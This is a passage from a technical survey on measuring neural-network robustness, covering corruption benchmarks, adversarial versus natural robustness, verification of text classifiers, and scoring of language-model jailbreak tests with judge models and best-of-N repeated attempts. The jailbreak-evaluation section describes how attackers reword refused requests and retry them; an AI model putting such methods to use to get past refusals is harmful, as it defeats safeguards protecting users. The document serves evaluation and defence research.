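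LAION-C was built to replace ImageNet-C and uses six artificial distortions that are rare on the web, including mosaics made of other pictures, bent vertical lines, and stickers that hide the object. It has 16 broad classes and about 131,000 images. Nearly all the networks tested had levelled off at high accuracy on a 16-class version of ImageNet-C, but their accuracy on LAION-C still varied widely.

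Li and colleagues measured how unfamiliar the distortions are more directly by comparing image features with the Fréchet inception distance, which is larger when the features of two image collections differ more in their averages and spreads. The distance was about 70 between LAION and LAION-C and about 40 between LAION and ImageNet-C. Lower accuracy doesn't show that the distortions are unfamiliar, because the team tuned the strongest level until either people or a vision transformer did no better than guessing.

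In their fine-tuning experiment, a large transformer's average accuracy over the six distortions rose from 57% to 88% after training on images with the same distortions, while its accuracy on undistorted images fell from 99.8% to 99.2%. A web-trained network's good ImageNet-C score could therefore be due in large part to having seen similar distortions in training, though nobody has measured how much.

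The best networks also did well on LAION-C, so familiarity with the distortions does not fully explain their performance. Li and colleagues tested 19 people in a laboratory, and the best networks matched or beat the best person on most distortions. People remained ahead of every network on the strongest vertical-line distortion. This comparison uses the best of 58 networks for each distortion, so it does not establish that any one network sees as well as a person. Contamination matters less to operators than to researchers, because a network that learned to recognize blurred objects from its training images will still recognize them in use. But its ImageNet-C score is weak evidence of how it will handle a disturbance that was in neither its training data nor ImageNet-C.

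### Does adversarial robustness carry over?

Some evidence suggests that robustness to adversarial attacks carries over to common corruptions. Hendrycks and Dietterich tested adversarial logit pairing, a defence that stronger attacks had already broken. On sequences of slightly noisy, blurred or shifted small images, it made a network's label flip 41% less often. *Robust NAS under adversarial training* (2024) evaluated 6,466 network designs and found that robust accuracy on CIFAR-10 correlated fairly strongly with accuracy under every common corruption except contrast. However, this correlation may arise only because better designs do better on both tests.

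The effect of adversarial training on robustness to natural shifts depends on the shift. Taori and colleagues tested networks on two sets of neighbouring video frames, which look almost alike to people. Adversarially trained networks were on average 6.7 and 4.9 points more accurate than their low clean accuracy predicted (effective robustness). However, adversarially trained ResNet-50 networks were on average 8.5 and 0.7 points less accurate than the same network with ordinary training (relative robustness). On ImageNet-R, one adversarially trained network gained on both measures, with an effective robustness of 22.7 points and a relative robustness of 5.7 points. On ImageNetV2, effective robustness had a correlation of −0.05 with robustness to PGD attacks and 0.24 with robustness to corruptions, so neither predicts it well.

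Adversarial training can even make a network depend more on backgrounds. *Explicit Tradeoffs between Adversarial and Natural Distributional Robustness* (Moayeri, Banihashem and Feizi, 2022) explains that an attacker with an ℓ2 budget has to divide it among the features the network uses, so a network that uses the water as well as the duck is harder to fool. But that network then fails when the duck is on grass. An ℓ∞ attacker can change every pixel by the full budget, so using the background helps less against it.

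In a comparison of 20 adversarially trained residual networks with ordinary ones, the adversarially trained networks' accuracy on ImageNet-C fell in proportion to their clean accuracy, but their accuracy on ObjectNet fell further. The ObjectNet result is less convincing than it looks, because ordinary networks with lower clean accuracy also keep a smaller proportion of it under shift. On the line from *Interpreting CLIP*, an ordinary network with 76% clean accuracy keeps 46% of that accuracy under shift, and one with 60% keeps 39%. Some of the extra loss on ObjectNet is therefore expected of any network with lower clean accuracy.

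Swapping image backgrounds provides better evidence. Replacing a background from the same class with a random one reduced the accuracy of an ordinary ResNet-50 by 9.7%, and that of a ResNet-50 trained against ℓ2 attacks with a budget of 5 by 18.9%. Nine of the ten ℓ2-trained networks lost more accuracy than their ordinary counterparts. Only five of the ten ℓ∞-trained networks did, as one would expect if ℓ∞ training had no effect.

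*A Comprehensive Study on Robustness of Image Classification Models* (2023) also found a trade-off between adversarial and natural robustness among networks with the same architecture, in a benchmark of 55 models. *Optimism in the Face of Adversity* (2020) takes a middle position that fits these results. It holds that adversarial robustness can stand in for robustness to some corruptions but fails as a guide when the attack's distance measure doesn't match the real change. For example, a new background is a very large change in any pixel norm.

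Corruption benchmarks are an imperfect substitute too. *Using Synthetic Corruptions to Measure Robustness to Natural Distribution Shifts* (2021) reports that some selections of corruptions predict natural robustness much better than others. Taori and colleagues found that brightness and Gaussian blur were among the better predictors, but training on these two did not make networks substantially more robust to new datasets.

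### Sampling and labels in operation

ImageNet-C gives snow the same weight as JPEG compression, but an operator needs weights that match expected use. If condition k makes up a share w_k of the inputs and the network's accuracy under that condition is a_k, the expected accuracy is Σ_k w_k a_k.

Suppose a road camera operates in dry daylight 70% of the time, at night 20%, in rain 9% and in snow 1%, with accuracies of 96%, 88%, 80% and 60%. Its expected accuracy, weighted by how often each condition occurs, is 92.6%, while the unweighted average is 81%. A random sample of 1,000 images would contain only about ten with snow. If six of those were classified correctly, the 95% interval for accuracy in snow would run from 31% to 83%. Labelling 250 images from each condition and then weighting the results narrows the margin for snow to about six points either way, and widens the margin for overall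 accuracy only from 1.6 to 1.9 points. The images should come from many days and places, since a thousand frames from one afternoon are nearly identical.

Correct labels often arrive late or only for some inputs. In a factory, staff may inspect the parts that a network flags as defective and ship the rest. Suppose it flags 300 of 10,000 parts and 240 of these are defective. Staff can estimate how many defective parts the network missed only by also checking some of the parts that passed. If they check 500 of those 9,700 parts at random and find two defective, the best estimate is that the network missed 39 defective parts and caught 86% of the total. The 95% interval for that percentage is wide, from 63% to 96%. When labels take months to arrive, the reported accuracy describes inputs from months ago, so the report should say when those inputs were received.

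### Estimating accuracy without labels

The simplest estimate of accuracy uses the network's confidence. If the network assigns its chosen labels an average probability of 90%, and its probabilities are reliable, about 90% of the labels are right. Probabilities that are reliable on the test set may not be reliable after the inputs shift, and a network that is confidently wrong will receive a high estimate.

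Another approach compares two networks. Their agreement is the share of inputs to which they give the same label, even if that label is wrong, so computing it doesn't require correct labels. *Effective Robustness against Natural Distribution Shifts for Models with Different Training Data* describes an earlier finding that agreement on clean data and agreement on shifted data often lie on a line across pairs of networks. Researchers can use this pattern to check whether accuracies also lie on a line, in which case clean accuracy predicts accuracy under shift. The relation between the accuracies fails for some corruptions and some real-world shifts, and occasionally higher clean accuracy goes with lower accuracy under shift.

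*Robustness of Vision Foundation Models to Common Perturbations* (2026) measures stability by comparing a network's internal description of an image before and after a change such as JPEG compression. One of its measures is cosine similarity, which is 1 when the two descriptions point in the same direction. Such comparisons need no labels, but like standard robustness, they don't show whether the network is right.

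All of these methods must assume something about the shift, because without the correct labels, the same images and outputs are compatible with any accuracy. The only way to test that assumption is to label a small sample of inputs from current use.

### Scoring a monitor that rejects inputs

A monitor scores each input for unfamiliarity and rejects those that score above a threshold, usually by passing them to a person. It can wrongly reject a familiar input (a false alarm) or accept an unfamiliar one (a miss). Lowering the threshold reduces misses but increases false alarms, so a miss rate means little without the false-alarm rate at the same threshold.

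In a hypothetical example, a network receives 1,000 inputs, 900 familiar and 100 unfamiliar. It labels 855 of the familiar inputs and 40 of the unfamiliar ones correctly. A monitor meant to reject unfamiliar inputs rejects 80 of them, a miss rate of 20%, and 45 familiar ones, a false-alarm rate of 5%. The network would have labelled 30 of the rejected familiar inputs and 30 of the rejected unfamiliar ones correctly.

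| Inputs | Number | Correct | Wrong | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| All, without a monitor | 1,000 | 895 | 105 | 89.5% |
| Accepted | 875 | 835 | 40 | 95.4% |
| Rejected | 125 | 60 | 65 | 48.0% |

Reported accuracy rises by almost six points although the network is the same. The monitor keeps 65 wrong labels from reaching the user, but it also withholds 60 correct ones, and somebody has to deal with the 125 rejected inputs. A stricter monitor could raise accuracy on accepted inputs further by accepting only the easiest ones. A report of this accuracy therefore has to include the share of inputs accepted, here 87.5%, and a comparison between two systems should use the same share for both or show accuracy at every share.

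The value of an alarm also depends on how common unfamiliar inputs are. In the example, 36% of alarms are false. If only 1% of inputs were unfamiliar and both error rates stayed the same, 86% of alarms would be false, and staff might stop taking them seriously. This problem doesn't show up in test sets with equal numbers of familiar and unfamiliar images.

Where attacks are possible, the test needs an adaptive attack that looks for inputs the network mislabels and the monitor accepts.

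### ISO/IEC 24029 and the EU AI Act

ISO/IEC 24029 is the international standards series on the robustness of neural networks. Part 1, from 2021, is a technical report that describes assessment methods without setting a pass mark. Wang and colleagues report that it mainly concerns changes in the input data, such as a change of domain. Part 2 covers formal methods, which rely on proofs. Its 2022 draft defines a domain as the set of possible inputs, characterised by attributes of the environment. In practice, an engineer has to state where the network will operate before claiming that it is robust there.

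Article 15 of the EU AI Act requires high-risk systems to achieve an appropriate level of accuracy, robustness and cybersecurity and to maintain it throughout their life. The instructions for use must declare the system's accuracy and the metrics used to measure it. Systems must be as resilient as possible to errors and faults, including those that arise from their surroundings. Where appropriate, providers must also take measures against adversarial examples and tampering with training data. The article does not specify a perturbation norm or budget, a benchmark or a minimum score, so providers have to justify their choice of measurements.

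These duties were to apply from August 2026, but an amending law, the Digital Omnibus, postponed them. According to *EU Digital Omnibus on AI Enters Into Force* (National Law Review, July 2026), the new dates are 2 December 2027 for the high-risk uses that the Act lists itself, such as recruitment, and 2 August 2028 for AI in products that other EU safety laws already regulate.

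## Measuring the robustness of text classifiers and language models

Robustness proofs and attacks for image classifiers rely on a distance between images, but text has no comparable distance. Adding the single word "no" to "pain when straightening knee" reverses its meaning. "Are you a robot?" and "Am I speaking with a person?" are the same question, although they share only the word "a". A limit on the number of changed words would therefore allow some changes that reverse the meaning and forbid most paraphrases.

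Both examples come from *NLP Verification* (Casadio, Dinkar and colleagues, 2024), a study by some of the researchers who compared the four definitions of robustness. The study uses a list of permitted edits instead of a distance. Some imitate typing errors, such as a doubled or missing letter. Others delete, repeat or reorder words, or change the tense of a verb. A language model also rephrases whole sentences.

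Whether an edit is harmless depends on the task. "Can u tell me if you are not a chatbot?" is still a question about the system's identity, so Casadio and colleagues allowed added negations in such questions but not in medical ones. They also cite Jia and colleagues' example that replacing "good" with "best" can change whether one sentence follows from another.

The simplest test runs a classifier on edited sentences. One classifier for recognising questions about whether the user is talking to a robot found 91.3% of them in the original test set but only 71.9% in the edited one. Adversarial training raised these figures to 98.6% and 94.7%. However, the share of flagged sentences in the original test set that were such questions fell from 95.7% to 85.0%. Like ImageNet-C, this test measures average performance on altered inputs, not worst-case performance.

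### From sentences to a region

To prove something about sentences that nobody has tested, Casadio and colleagues convert text into a form that an ordinary verifier can handle:

1. Take a sentence from the class that the classifier has to recognise.
2. Generate variants that should have the same meaning.
3. Use an embedding model to turn each sentence into a vector, a fixed-length list of numbers. The model's training aims to place sentences with similar meanings close together.
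4. Find the lowest and highest value of each number across these vectors. The limits define a box, or hyper-rectangle.
5. Ask a verifier to prove that the classifier assigns every point in the box to the right class.

If v_0, …, v_n are the vectors of the original sentence and its n variants, the box contains every z with

min_i v_ij ≤ z_j ≤ max_i v_ij for each coordinate j.

For example, three sentences with vectors (0.2, 0.5), (0.3, 0.6) and (0.4, 0.9) give a box that runs from 0.2 to 0.4 in the first coordinate and from 0.5 to 0.9 in the second. Before drawing a box, the researchers rotate the coordinates to match the directions in which the vectors vary most, which makes the box tighter.

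Four of them used this method to build safeNLP, a VNN-COMP benchmark. It draws on two datasets. R-U-A-Robot has 6,800 sentences, half of them treated as questions about whether the system is a robot, and the other dataset has 2,917 medical and non-medical queries. According to Ladner and colleagues, there is one classifier for each dataset, with 30 inputs, 128 ReLU units and two outputs. The benchmark has 1,080 randomly selected specifications, each with a limit of 20 seconds. (The competition's own statistics list one network and 1,054 specifications for the 1,080 instances.)

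The 662 valid counterexamples from 2026 mean that at most 39% of the properties can be true. A counterexample for an image classifier is an image that somebody could submit, but here it is a list of 30 numbers, and there may be no sentence with that embedding. An attacker may therefore be unable to fool the classifiers on some of the other 61%, and robustness to real sentences could be higher than 39%.

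### What the proof covers

A proof for a box covers every sentence whose vector falls inside it, but there may be very few such sentences. A box in 30 dimensions has about a billion corners, and at most 17 sentences (an original and 16 variants) determine its limits. Casadio and colleagues therefore report both *verifiability*, the share of regions for which the verifier finds a proof, and *generalisability*, the share of a large set of edited sentences whose vectors fall inside at least one region.

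The table gives both for classifiers with ordinary training, using the verifier ERAN. The cubes are ℓ∞ balls around single sentences. Polyjuice is a language model that rewrites sentences.

| Data | Region | Verifiability (%) | Generalisability (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| R-U-A-Robot | Cube, ε = 0.005 | 88.67 | 1.95 |
| R-U-A-Robot | Cube, ε = 0.05 | 0.00 | 38.47 |
| R-U-A-Robot | Box around word edits | 1.80 | 47.67 |
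| Medical | Cube, ε = 0.005 | 97.86 | 0.09 |
| Medical | Cube, ε = 0.05 | 5.00 | 28.49 |
| Medical | Box around Polyjuice variants | 50.09 | 28.74 |

The small medical cubes have an excellent verification score, so anyone who saw only that score would choose them, but they contain only 10 of the 11,209 edited sentences.

Casadio and colleagues conclude that boxes drawn around variants achieve higher verifiability and generalisability than cubes. The evidence is good for verifiability but weaker for generalisability, at least on the medical data, where the boxes have about 200 times the average volume of the larger cubes but contain only 28 more sentences.

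The test also favours the boxes, because its sentences are edited versions of the same originals the researchers drew the boxes around, and were made partly with the same edits. Some edits, such as changing the tense of a sentence with a single verb, have only one possible result. Some test sentences are therefore probably identical to ones used to define a box, so they must fall inside it. The 47.67% does not estimate what share of real users' questions the boxes would cover, which would require questions from people who had no part in creating the dataset.

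Adversarial training and a better verifier raise verifiability considerably. With Marabou, verifiability for the Polyjuice boxes was 61.57% after ordinary training and 82.24% after adversarial training inside the boxes. With α,β-CROWN, it reached 88.41% on the adversarially trained classifier. Adding the variants to the training data without an attack lowered verifiability with Marabou to 38.22%. None of these methods changes which sentences are in the boxes. More than half of the edited R-U-A-Robot sentences are outside all the boxes, so the proofs do not show whether the classifier recognises those questions.

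A box can also contain sentences that differ in meaning from the original. Asked to rephrase "i really like too chat to a human. are you one?", the language model Vicuna produced "Do you take pleasure in having a conversation with someone?", which omits the question about the system's identity. Two people checked 290 pairs of original and edited sentences. For Vicuna's versions of R-U-A-Robot sentences, one judged the original label wrong in 20% of cases and the other in 24%. The full pipeline uses five such versions of each sentence. If each version had an independent 20% chance of a wrong label, 1 − 0.8⁵ = 67% of the boxes would include at least one mislabelled version. The true share is probably lower, because errors tend to cluster on awkward sentences.

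If the verifier proves that the classifier assigns all of such a box to one class, the classifier is certain to mislabel the stray sentence inside it. The proof is correct, but the specification is wrong. The harm depends on the class. Wrongly treating a harmless question as medical is a nuisance, but if the verified class is "safe to answer", the same fault lets a dangerous question through.

Casadio and colleagues tried to remove bad variants by discarding those whose vectors pointed in a clearly different direction from the original's. This removed a third of Vicuna's versions of the R-U-A-Robot questions. However, the filter relies on the embedding model, so it cannot detect a sentence that the model has put in the wrong place. They also proposed a third measure, *embedding error*, which is the share of regions that contain at least one known sentence of another class. Like an attack,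 this test can find faults but cannot show that there are none.

All three figures are necessary because the proof is useful only for sentences that nobody has tried. Anyone who has a specific sentence can find its label by running the classifier.

Other methods avoid empty regions by starting from a finite list of substitutions. If each word in a ten-word sentence has five permitted replacements, there are 6¹⁰, or about 60 million, possible sentences, and a user could type any of them. Jia and colleagues used interval bounds to cover such a set without checking each sentence. The usefulness of the guarantee still depends on how well the replacements were chosen.

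Randomized smoothing works with larger language models, but published text certificates differ in strength. The methods that Casadio and colleagues surveyed allow failure probabilities from 0.1% to 5%.

### Scoring a language model's answers

A model that writes free text has no fixed list of labels, so the evaluator needs another way to recognise a failure. In a common test, an attacker rewords requests that the model should refuse, and a person or a program judges whether each answer is harmful. The attack success rate is the share of reworded requests that produce a harmful answer.

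Searching answers for a set phrase takes little compute but is an unreliable way to detect refusals. Casadio and colleagues told Vicuna to answer every medical question with a fixed statement that it was not authorised to give medical advice. Several answers contained the statement and then gave the advice anyway. A program that looks only for the statement would count these as refusals. Casadio and colleagues also left out about 40% of the answers, which had come back empty because of technical errors. If those errors were more common for some kinds of question, the score would be biased.

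People can read the whole answer, but they are slow and don't always agree, so many evaluators use a second language model as a judge. *A Coin Flip for Safety* (2026) compared such judges with human labels and found that, under the shifts in data that attacks cause, the best available judges were on average no better than chance.

Two kinds of error matter. Let p be the true share of harmful answers, m the share of harmful answers that the judge misses, and f the share of harmless answers that it wrongly flags. The reported rate is

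r = p(1 − m) + (1 − p)f.

Suppose two attacks, A and B, each produce 100 harmful answers in 1,000, and the judge misses 20% of harmful answers for both. Attack B produces more garbled replies, which cause more judging errors, so f is 25% for B but 5% for A.

| | Attack A | Attack B |
|---|---|---|
| Harmful answers | 100 | 100 |
| Harmful answers that the judge flags | 80 | 80 |
| Harmless answers that the judge flags | 45 | 225 |
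| Reported success rate | 12.5% | 30.5% |
| True success rate | 10% | 10% |

B appears more than twice as effective, although the attacks are equally good. Misses instead lower the measured rate. If the judge never flags a harmless answer but misses 60% of the harmful ones, a true rate of 50% appears as 20%.

If m and f add up to 1, the reported rate doesn't depend on p. For example, a judge that decides by coin toss reports a rate of about 50% whether an attack always works or never does.

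Unlike for image classifiers, attack results here don't give an upper bound on robustness, because some of the counted successes may be false positives. With an unreliable judge, a measured success rate can be too high or too low.

If m and f are known, an evaluator can correct the rate:

p = (r − f) / (1 − m − f).

For attack B this gives (0.305 − 0.25)/0.55 = 10%, as it should. In practice, the correction needs many human labels. If people check 100 harmless answers to estimate f, the margin of error in f is about 8.5 points, which alone produces a margin of 14 points in the corrected rate. If they label 100 randomly chosen answers instead, they can estimate p directly, with a margin of about 6 points. The error rates also have to be measured on the same attack and model, since a judge that works well on ordinary answers may fail on the ones an attack produces.

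*A Coin Flip for Safety* introduces two datasets to reduce the problem. JudgeStressTest contains difficult cases with human labels for testing new judges, and ReliableBench contains data carefully selected to make safety evaluations more reliable. If this selection favours requests whose answers are easy to judge, the resulting success rate may not apply to harder requests. The study also covers only particular attacks and models, and it did not examine how defences such as adversarial training change the answers. According to the paper, such changes could make judges even less accurate.

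### Repeated attempts and sampling randomness

Language models usually choose each word partly at random, so the same request can be refused once and answered the next time. An attacker who can try again needs only one success. If every attempt succeeds independently with probability q, the chance of at least one success in k attempts is

1 − (1 − q)^k.

With q = 1%, this probability is 63% after 100 attempts and 99% after 500. A model that looks safe in a test with one attempt per request may therefore offer little protection against a user who keeps trying.

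The formula is reliable for one request but not for a success rate averaged over many requests. Suppose the model answers 10% of the requests on one attempt in ten and never answers the other 90%. The average success rate per attempt is still 1%, but after 100 attempts only 10% of the requests have succeeded, while the formula gives 63%. For a given average rate, the formula gives the highest possible result, which occurs when all requests are equally vulnerable. An evaluator has to make repeated attempts on each request to measure the real figure.

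Repetition also magnifies the judge's false positives. Suppose that a model never gives a harmful answer, but the judge wrongly flags 2% of its answers. After 100 attempts per request, the reported success rate is 1 − 0.98¹⁰⁰, or 87%. Best-of-N (BoN) attacks try many versions of a request and succeed if any one works. The buildup of false positives helps explain why *A Coin Flip for Safety* attributes part of the reported gains from these attacks to errors by judges. Checking by hand takes fairly little work, because people need to read only the answers that the judge has flagged. If they find that a flagged answer is harmless, the attack on that request should continue.

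Small test sets add uncertainty. If 15 of 50 requests succeed, the reported rate is 30%, but the 95% interval runs from 19% to 44%. If none succeeds, the true rate could still be as high as about 7%.

Running each request several times improves the precision of a test less than one might expect. Suppose that 60% of requests never succeed and the other 40% succeed on 75% of attempts, so the true success rate per attempt is 30%. The table shows how precisely different tests would measure this rate.

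| Test | Answers to score | Margin of error (points) |
|---|---|---|
| 100 requests, one attempt each | 100 | ±9.0 |
| 100 requests, ten attempts each | 1,000 | ±7.4 |
| 1,000 requests, one attempt each | 1,000 | ±2.8 |

Extra attempts at each request average out the randomness in the answers but not the randomness in which requests were chosen. They are more useful for comparing two models on the same requests.

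Comparing attacks by success rate also requires equal effort from the attackers. An attack that succeeds 50% of the time within 25 attempts may be weaker than one that succeeds 30% of the time in a single attempt. Counting attempts is not enough, because one method may submit a simple rewording while another makes thousands of trial queries to prepare a single prompt. A fair comparison gives both attacks the same total number of queries, including preparation, and plots the success rate against that number. Comparisons between models also require equal effort. If one model has faced an adaptive attack and the other only a fixed list of old prompts, attacks may succeed less often against the second only because they were weaker.

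## Comparing robustness numbers across threat models

Two networks can be ranked by their robustness figures only if the figures come from the same threat model, or if the difference between the threat models has a known effect on the result. The most common difference is the norm, and no formula converts a figure for one norm into one for another.

### Why norms do not convert

For a perturbation δ of an image with d values,

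‖δ‖∞ ≤ ‖δ‖₂ ≤ √d · ‖δ‖∞.

The two norms are equal when only one value changes. They differ most, by a factor of √d, when every value changes by the same amount.

As the first section showed, changing all 3,072 values of a CIFAR-10 image by 8/255 gives an ℓ2 length of 1.74, about three and a half times the usual ℓ2 budget of 0.5. An attacker can also use the whole ℓ2 budget to change a single value by 127.5/255, about 16 times the ℓ∞ budget of 8/255. Each threat model allows images that the other excludes, so a network can withstand every change allowed by one and fail under the other.

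The gap between the norms grows with resolution. An ImageNet photograph at the usual 224 by 224 pixels has 150,528 values.

| | CIFAR-10 | ImageNet |
|---|---|---|
| Greatest ℓ2 length within an ℓ∞ budget of 4/255 | 0.87 | 6.09 |
| Greatest ℓ2 length within an ℓ∞ budget of 8/255 | 1.74 | 12.17 |
| Change per value if an ℓ2 budget of 0.5 is spread evenly | 2.3/255 | 0.33/255 |
| Largest change to one value within an ℓ2 budget of 0.5 | 127.5/255 | 127.5/255 |

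An attacker who spreads an ℓ2 budget of 0.5 evenly over an ImageNet photograph can change each pixel value by only a third of a brightness step. The same ℓ2 budget is therefore a much milder test on large images than on small ones, at least for changes spread over the whole image.

A proof for one ball also covers any ball inside it. On CIFAR-10, a proof for an ℓ2 budget of 0.5 also covers an ℓ∞ budget of 2.3/255, because no change within that ℓ∞ budget has an ℓ2 length above 0.5. A proof for an ℓ∞ budget of 8/255 covers an ℓ2 budget of 8/255, or 0.031. Both results are valid but provide little information about robustness at the budgets people usually test.

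Bunzel calls an ℓ2 budget of 0.5 on CIFAR-10 a weaker threat than an ℓ∞ budget of 8/255. The RobustBench averages are consistent with this, with mean robust accuracy of 76.36% on the ℓ2 list and 53.44% on the ℓ∞ list. But the lists contain different networks, so the averages don't show that any given network is more accurate under the ℓ2 budget. A network trained for the ℓ∞ budget may be less accurate under the ℓ2 budget, because neither budget allows every perturbation the other does.

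### Pixel scales and other units

Even within one norm, ε depends on the scale of the input. If a program divides pixel values by a standard deviation of 0.25, as in the section on deployment, an attack with ε = 8/255 on the rescaled values changes the pixels by only 2/255, so the network looks more robust than it is.

Colour images make the conversion harder because programs usually divide each colour channel by its own standard deviation. An engineer can convert an ℓ∞ budget by computing a separate limit for each channel. An ℓ2 ball in pixel values becomes an ellipsoid after rescaling, so no single radius describes it exactly. It is simpler to measure every perturbation in the original pixel values and put the rescaling inside the attacked program.

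Some papers use the 0-to-255 scale without saying so. In *Testing Robustness Against Unforeseen Adversaries*, Kang, Sun and colleagues (2019) trained one of their networks on ImageNet photographs with an ℓ2 budget of 9,600. On a 0-to-1 scale, no two 224 by 224 images can be more than 388 apart, so the budget must be on the 0-to-255 scale. Dividing by 255 gives 37.6 on the 0-to-1 scale. In any paper, a budget larger than the distance from an all-black to an all-white image is on a different scale from the one assumed.

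Outside images, a norm may have no clear meaning. *Beyond Gradient-Based Attacks* (2026), a study of classifiers used in computer security, observes that norm budgets correspond to what people can see in a picture, but that researchers rarely examine whether they make sense for tables of data. A row describing network traffic might contain a duration, a packet count and a port number. The meaning of an ε of 0.1 depends on how the engineer scaled each column, and some of the altered rows inside the ball may describe traffic that cannot exist.

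### Robustness to several threat models at once

A real attacker can choose which kind of change to make to an image. Joint robust accuracy, which many papers call union accuracy, is the share of images that a network classifies correctly under every change allowed by any of the listed threat models.

A network's robust accuracy under each of two threat models doesn't determine its joint robust accuracy, which is the share of images it classifies correctly under both. Suppose its robust accuracy is 60% under one threat model and 70% under the other, so it fails on 40% and 30% of images. If the 30% all lie among the 40%, the joint figure is 60%. If no image belongs to both groups, the network fails on 70% of images under one threat model or the other, and the joint figure is 30%.

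Clean accuracy narrows this range. An image that the network mislabels before any change counts as a failure under both threat models, so the two groups must overlap. With clean accuracy c and robust accuracies a₁ and a₂,

a₁ + a₂ − c ≤ joint robust accuracy ≤ min(a₁, a₂).

If the clean accuracy is 85%, the joint figure lies between 45% and 60%. When a₁ and a₂ come from attacks, only the upper limit is guaranteed to hold, because the true robust accuracies may be lower. An evaluator can measure the joint figure directly by recording results for each image and counting an image as broken if any attack under any threat model succeeds.

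*Generalist++* (2025) instead uses "union" for the average of the accuracies under ℓ∞ and ℓ2 attacks. In the example, this average is 65%, which is higher than the joint accuracy can be.

The budgets matter as much as the definition. *S2O* (2026) reports joint accuracy on CIFAR-10 for two sets of budgets. The first is ℓ∞ 2/255, ℓ2 0.5 and ℓ1 12, and the second is ℓ∞ 8/255, ℓ2 1.5 and ℓ1 12, where the ℓ1 norm is the sum of the absolute changes to all values. In the first set, the ℓ∞ test is redundant. Changing all 3,072 values by 2/255 gives an ℓ2 length of only 0.43, so the ℓ2 ball contains the entire ℓ∞ ball and the joint figure covers only two distinct threat models.

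Networks trained for ℓ∞ robustness tend to do worst against ℓ1 attacks, which can change a few input values by a lot. In Talluri's comparison of ten RobustBench networks, average accuracy over several norms was 12.3 points lower than ℓ∞ accuracy, and accuracy in the worst norm was 23.5 points lower. Talluri concludes that testing with one norm overestimates robustness, but this is true only if readers take an ℓ∞ figure to cover all small changes.

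Robustness to one norm can also trade off against robustness to another during training. In *Robust CurveMoE*, Zhang and Wang (2026) trained one network against ℓ1 attacks and another against ℓ∞ attacks, then constructed a continuous series of networks between them. Networks near each end did best against the norm used to train that end, while ℓ2 accuracy peaked at two points in between. The best ℓ1, ℓ2 and ℓ∞ accuracies in this series come from three different networks, so quoting them together would wrongly suggest that one network achieves all three.

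Zhang and Wang's own method combines several of these networks, called experts, and uses small components called routers to choose an expert for each image. They report a joint accuracy higher than the best competing method's by 2.37 points on CIFAR-100 and 2.13 points on ImageNet-100, a 100-class subset of ImageNet. They recognise the danger that an attacker can try to steer an image to an expert that handles it badly. Ordinary gradients are a poor guide to such an attack because a router switches abruptly from one expert to another. Gains of this size would be more convincing if they held up under an adaptive attack on the routers.

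### Attacks that the network was not trained for

A joint figure still covers only the threat models on its list. To find out how robustness carries over to others, Kang and colleagues built ImageNet-UA, a test with six attacks that a defender should not use in training. Each attack searches for the most harmful version of a change:

- an ℓ1 perturbation;
- a smooth warping of the image;
- a change to the frequency pattern stored in a JPEG file;
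- fog;
- snow;
- Gabor noise, a texture of short stripes.

The fog and snow resemble those in the corruption benchmarks, except that here an attacker optimises them.

Kang and colleagues score a network against each attack by adding up its accuracies at six attack strengths and dividing by the same sum for networks trained against that attack. A score of 100 means the network does as well as the networks trained against that attack. The table gives the ℓ∞ score and the average score over the six unforeseen attacks for 50-layer residual networks on ImageNet-100, with budgets converted to the 0-to-1 scale.

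| Training | Clean accuracy (%) | ℓ∞ score | Unforeseen attacks |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 86.7 | 7.3 | 14.0 |
| ℓ∞, 4/255 | 83.9 | 72.1 | 42.3 |
| ℓ∞, 8/255 | 79.8 | 82.6 | 42.2 |
| ℓ∞, 32/255 | 70.8 | 88.1 | 31.8 |
| ℓ2, 9.4 | 76.8 | 79.6 | 50.7 |

Moderate ℓ∞ training tripled the score against unforeseen attacks. Raising the perturbation budget from 4/255 to 32/255 then improved the ℓ∞ score by 16 points but lowered the score against unforeseen attacks by more than 10 points. Ranking the three ℓ∞-trained networks by ℓ∞ score would put the 32/255 network first, although it is the least robust of them to other changes.

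In *MultiRobustBench*, Dai, Mahloujifar and colleagues (2023) tested 16 defended CIFAR-10 networks against nine types of attack, including colour shifts and small movements of pixels, at 20 strengths each. They too compared each accuracy with that of a specialist, an 18-layer network trained against the same attack, by dividing the first by the second. Their average-case score is the mean of these ratios over all 180 attacks, and their worst-case score is the lowest.

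The best average-case score was 67.76, for a network trained with additional data against ℓ1, ℓ2 and ℓ∞ attacks. A network trained with a million synthetic images against only ℓ2 attacks scored nearly as high, at 65.44. Attacks that move pixels were generally the hardest to resist, and no network scored above 38.48 against elastic warping.

The best worst-case score was 3.30. Since a specialist's accuracy cannot exceed 100%, this network classified at most 3.3% of images correctly under at least one of the attacks. Dai and colleagues point out that random guessing would do better. The comparison is fair, but it also shows that a useless classifier can get the highest score. A classifier that always outputs "cat" is right on 10% of CIFAR-10 images under every attack, so its worst-case score would be at least 10, three times the best network's. The score also depends heavily on the strength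 of the strongest attacks in the set.

Scores from the two benchmarks are not interchangeable, even though both use specialists as a reference. Suppose a network's accuracy is 80% under a weak attack and 5% under a strong one, and the specialists reach 80% and 50%. Kang and colleagues divide the sum of the network's accuracies by the sum of the specialists', which gives 85/130, or a score of 65. Dai and colleagues average the two ratios, 80/80 and 5/50, which gives 55.

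The number of attacks in a benchmark can also mislead. *A Guide to Robust Generalization* (2025) tests 23 types of perturbation, but 12 of them are the four AutoAttack methods applied to three norms. Using four methods to search the same ball tests one threat model more thoroughly but doesn't add another, so those 12 types cover only three threat models. Computing time often limits coverage. According to *Position* (2024), a paper on resilience to adversarial examples, 18 attacks were proposed for one suite, but only eight were run, at three strengths, to limit computing time on ImageNet.

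In computer security, "unforeseen" can mean a new kind of attack. *Adversarial Robustness Is Not Zero-Day Generalization* (2026) measured how well four detectors of malicious network traffic recognised attack families left out of their training. It compared these rates with the detectors' worst-case robustness to perturbations of up to 0.2. The robustness figure was higher for every detector, by 23.5 points for a random forest (a collection of decision trees) and by 71.8 points for a transformer. A detector can therefore recognise slightly altered versions of known attacks almost perfectly and still miss a new family.

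### Larger budgets and longer attacks

Rankings can change within a single norm as ε grows. *Adversarial Frontiers* (Scionis, Melis and colleagues, 2026) compared AutoAttack rankings at several values of ε with those at RobustBench's usual budgets. Seventeen CIFAR-10 networks moved by at least five places under ℓ2 attacks, and all ten ImageNet networks moved by at least two under ℓ∞ attacks. Rankings change when the networks' curves of accuracy against ε cross, as they do for example networks A and B in the section on metrics.

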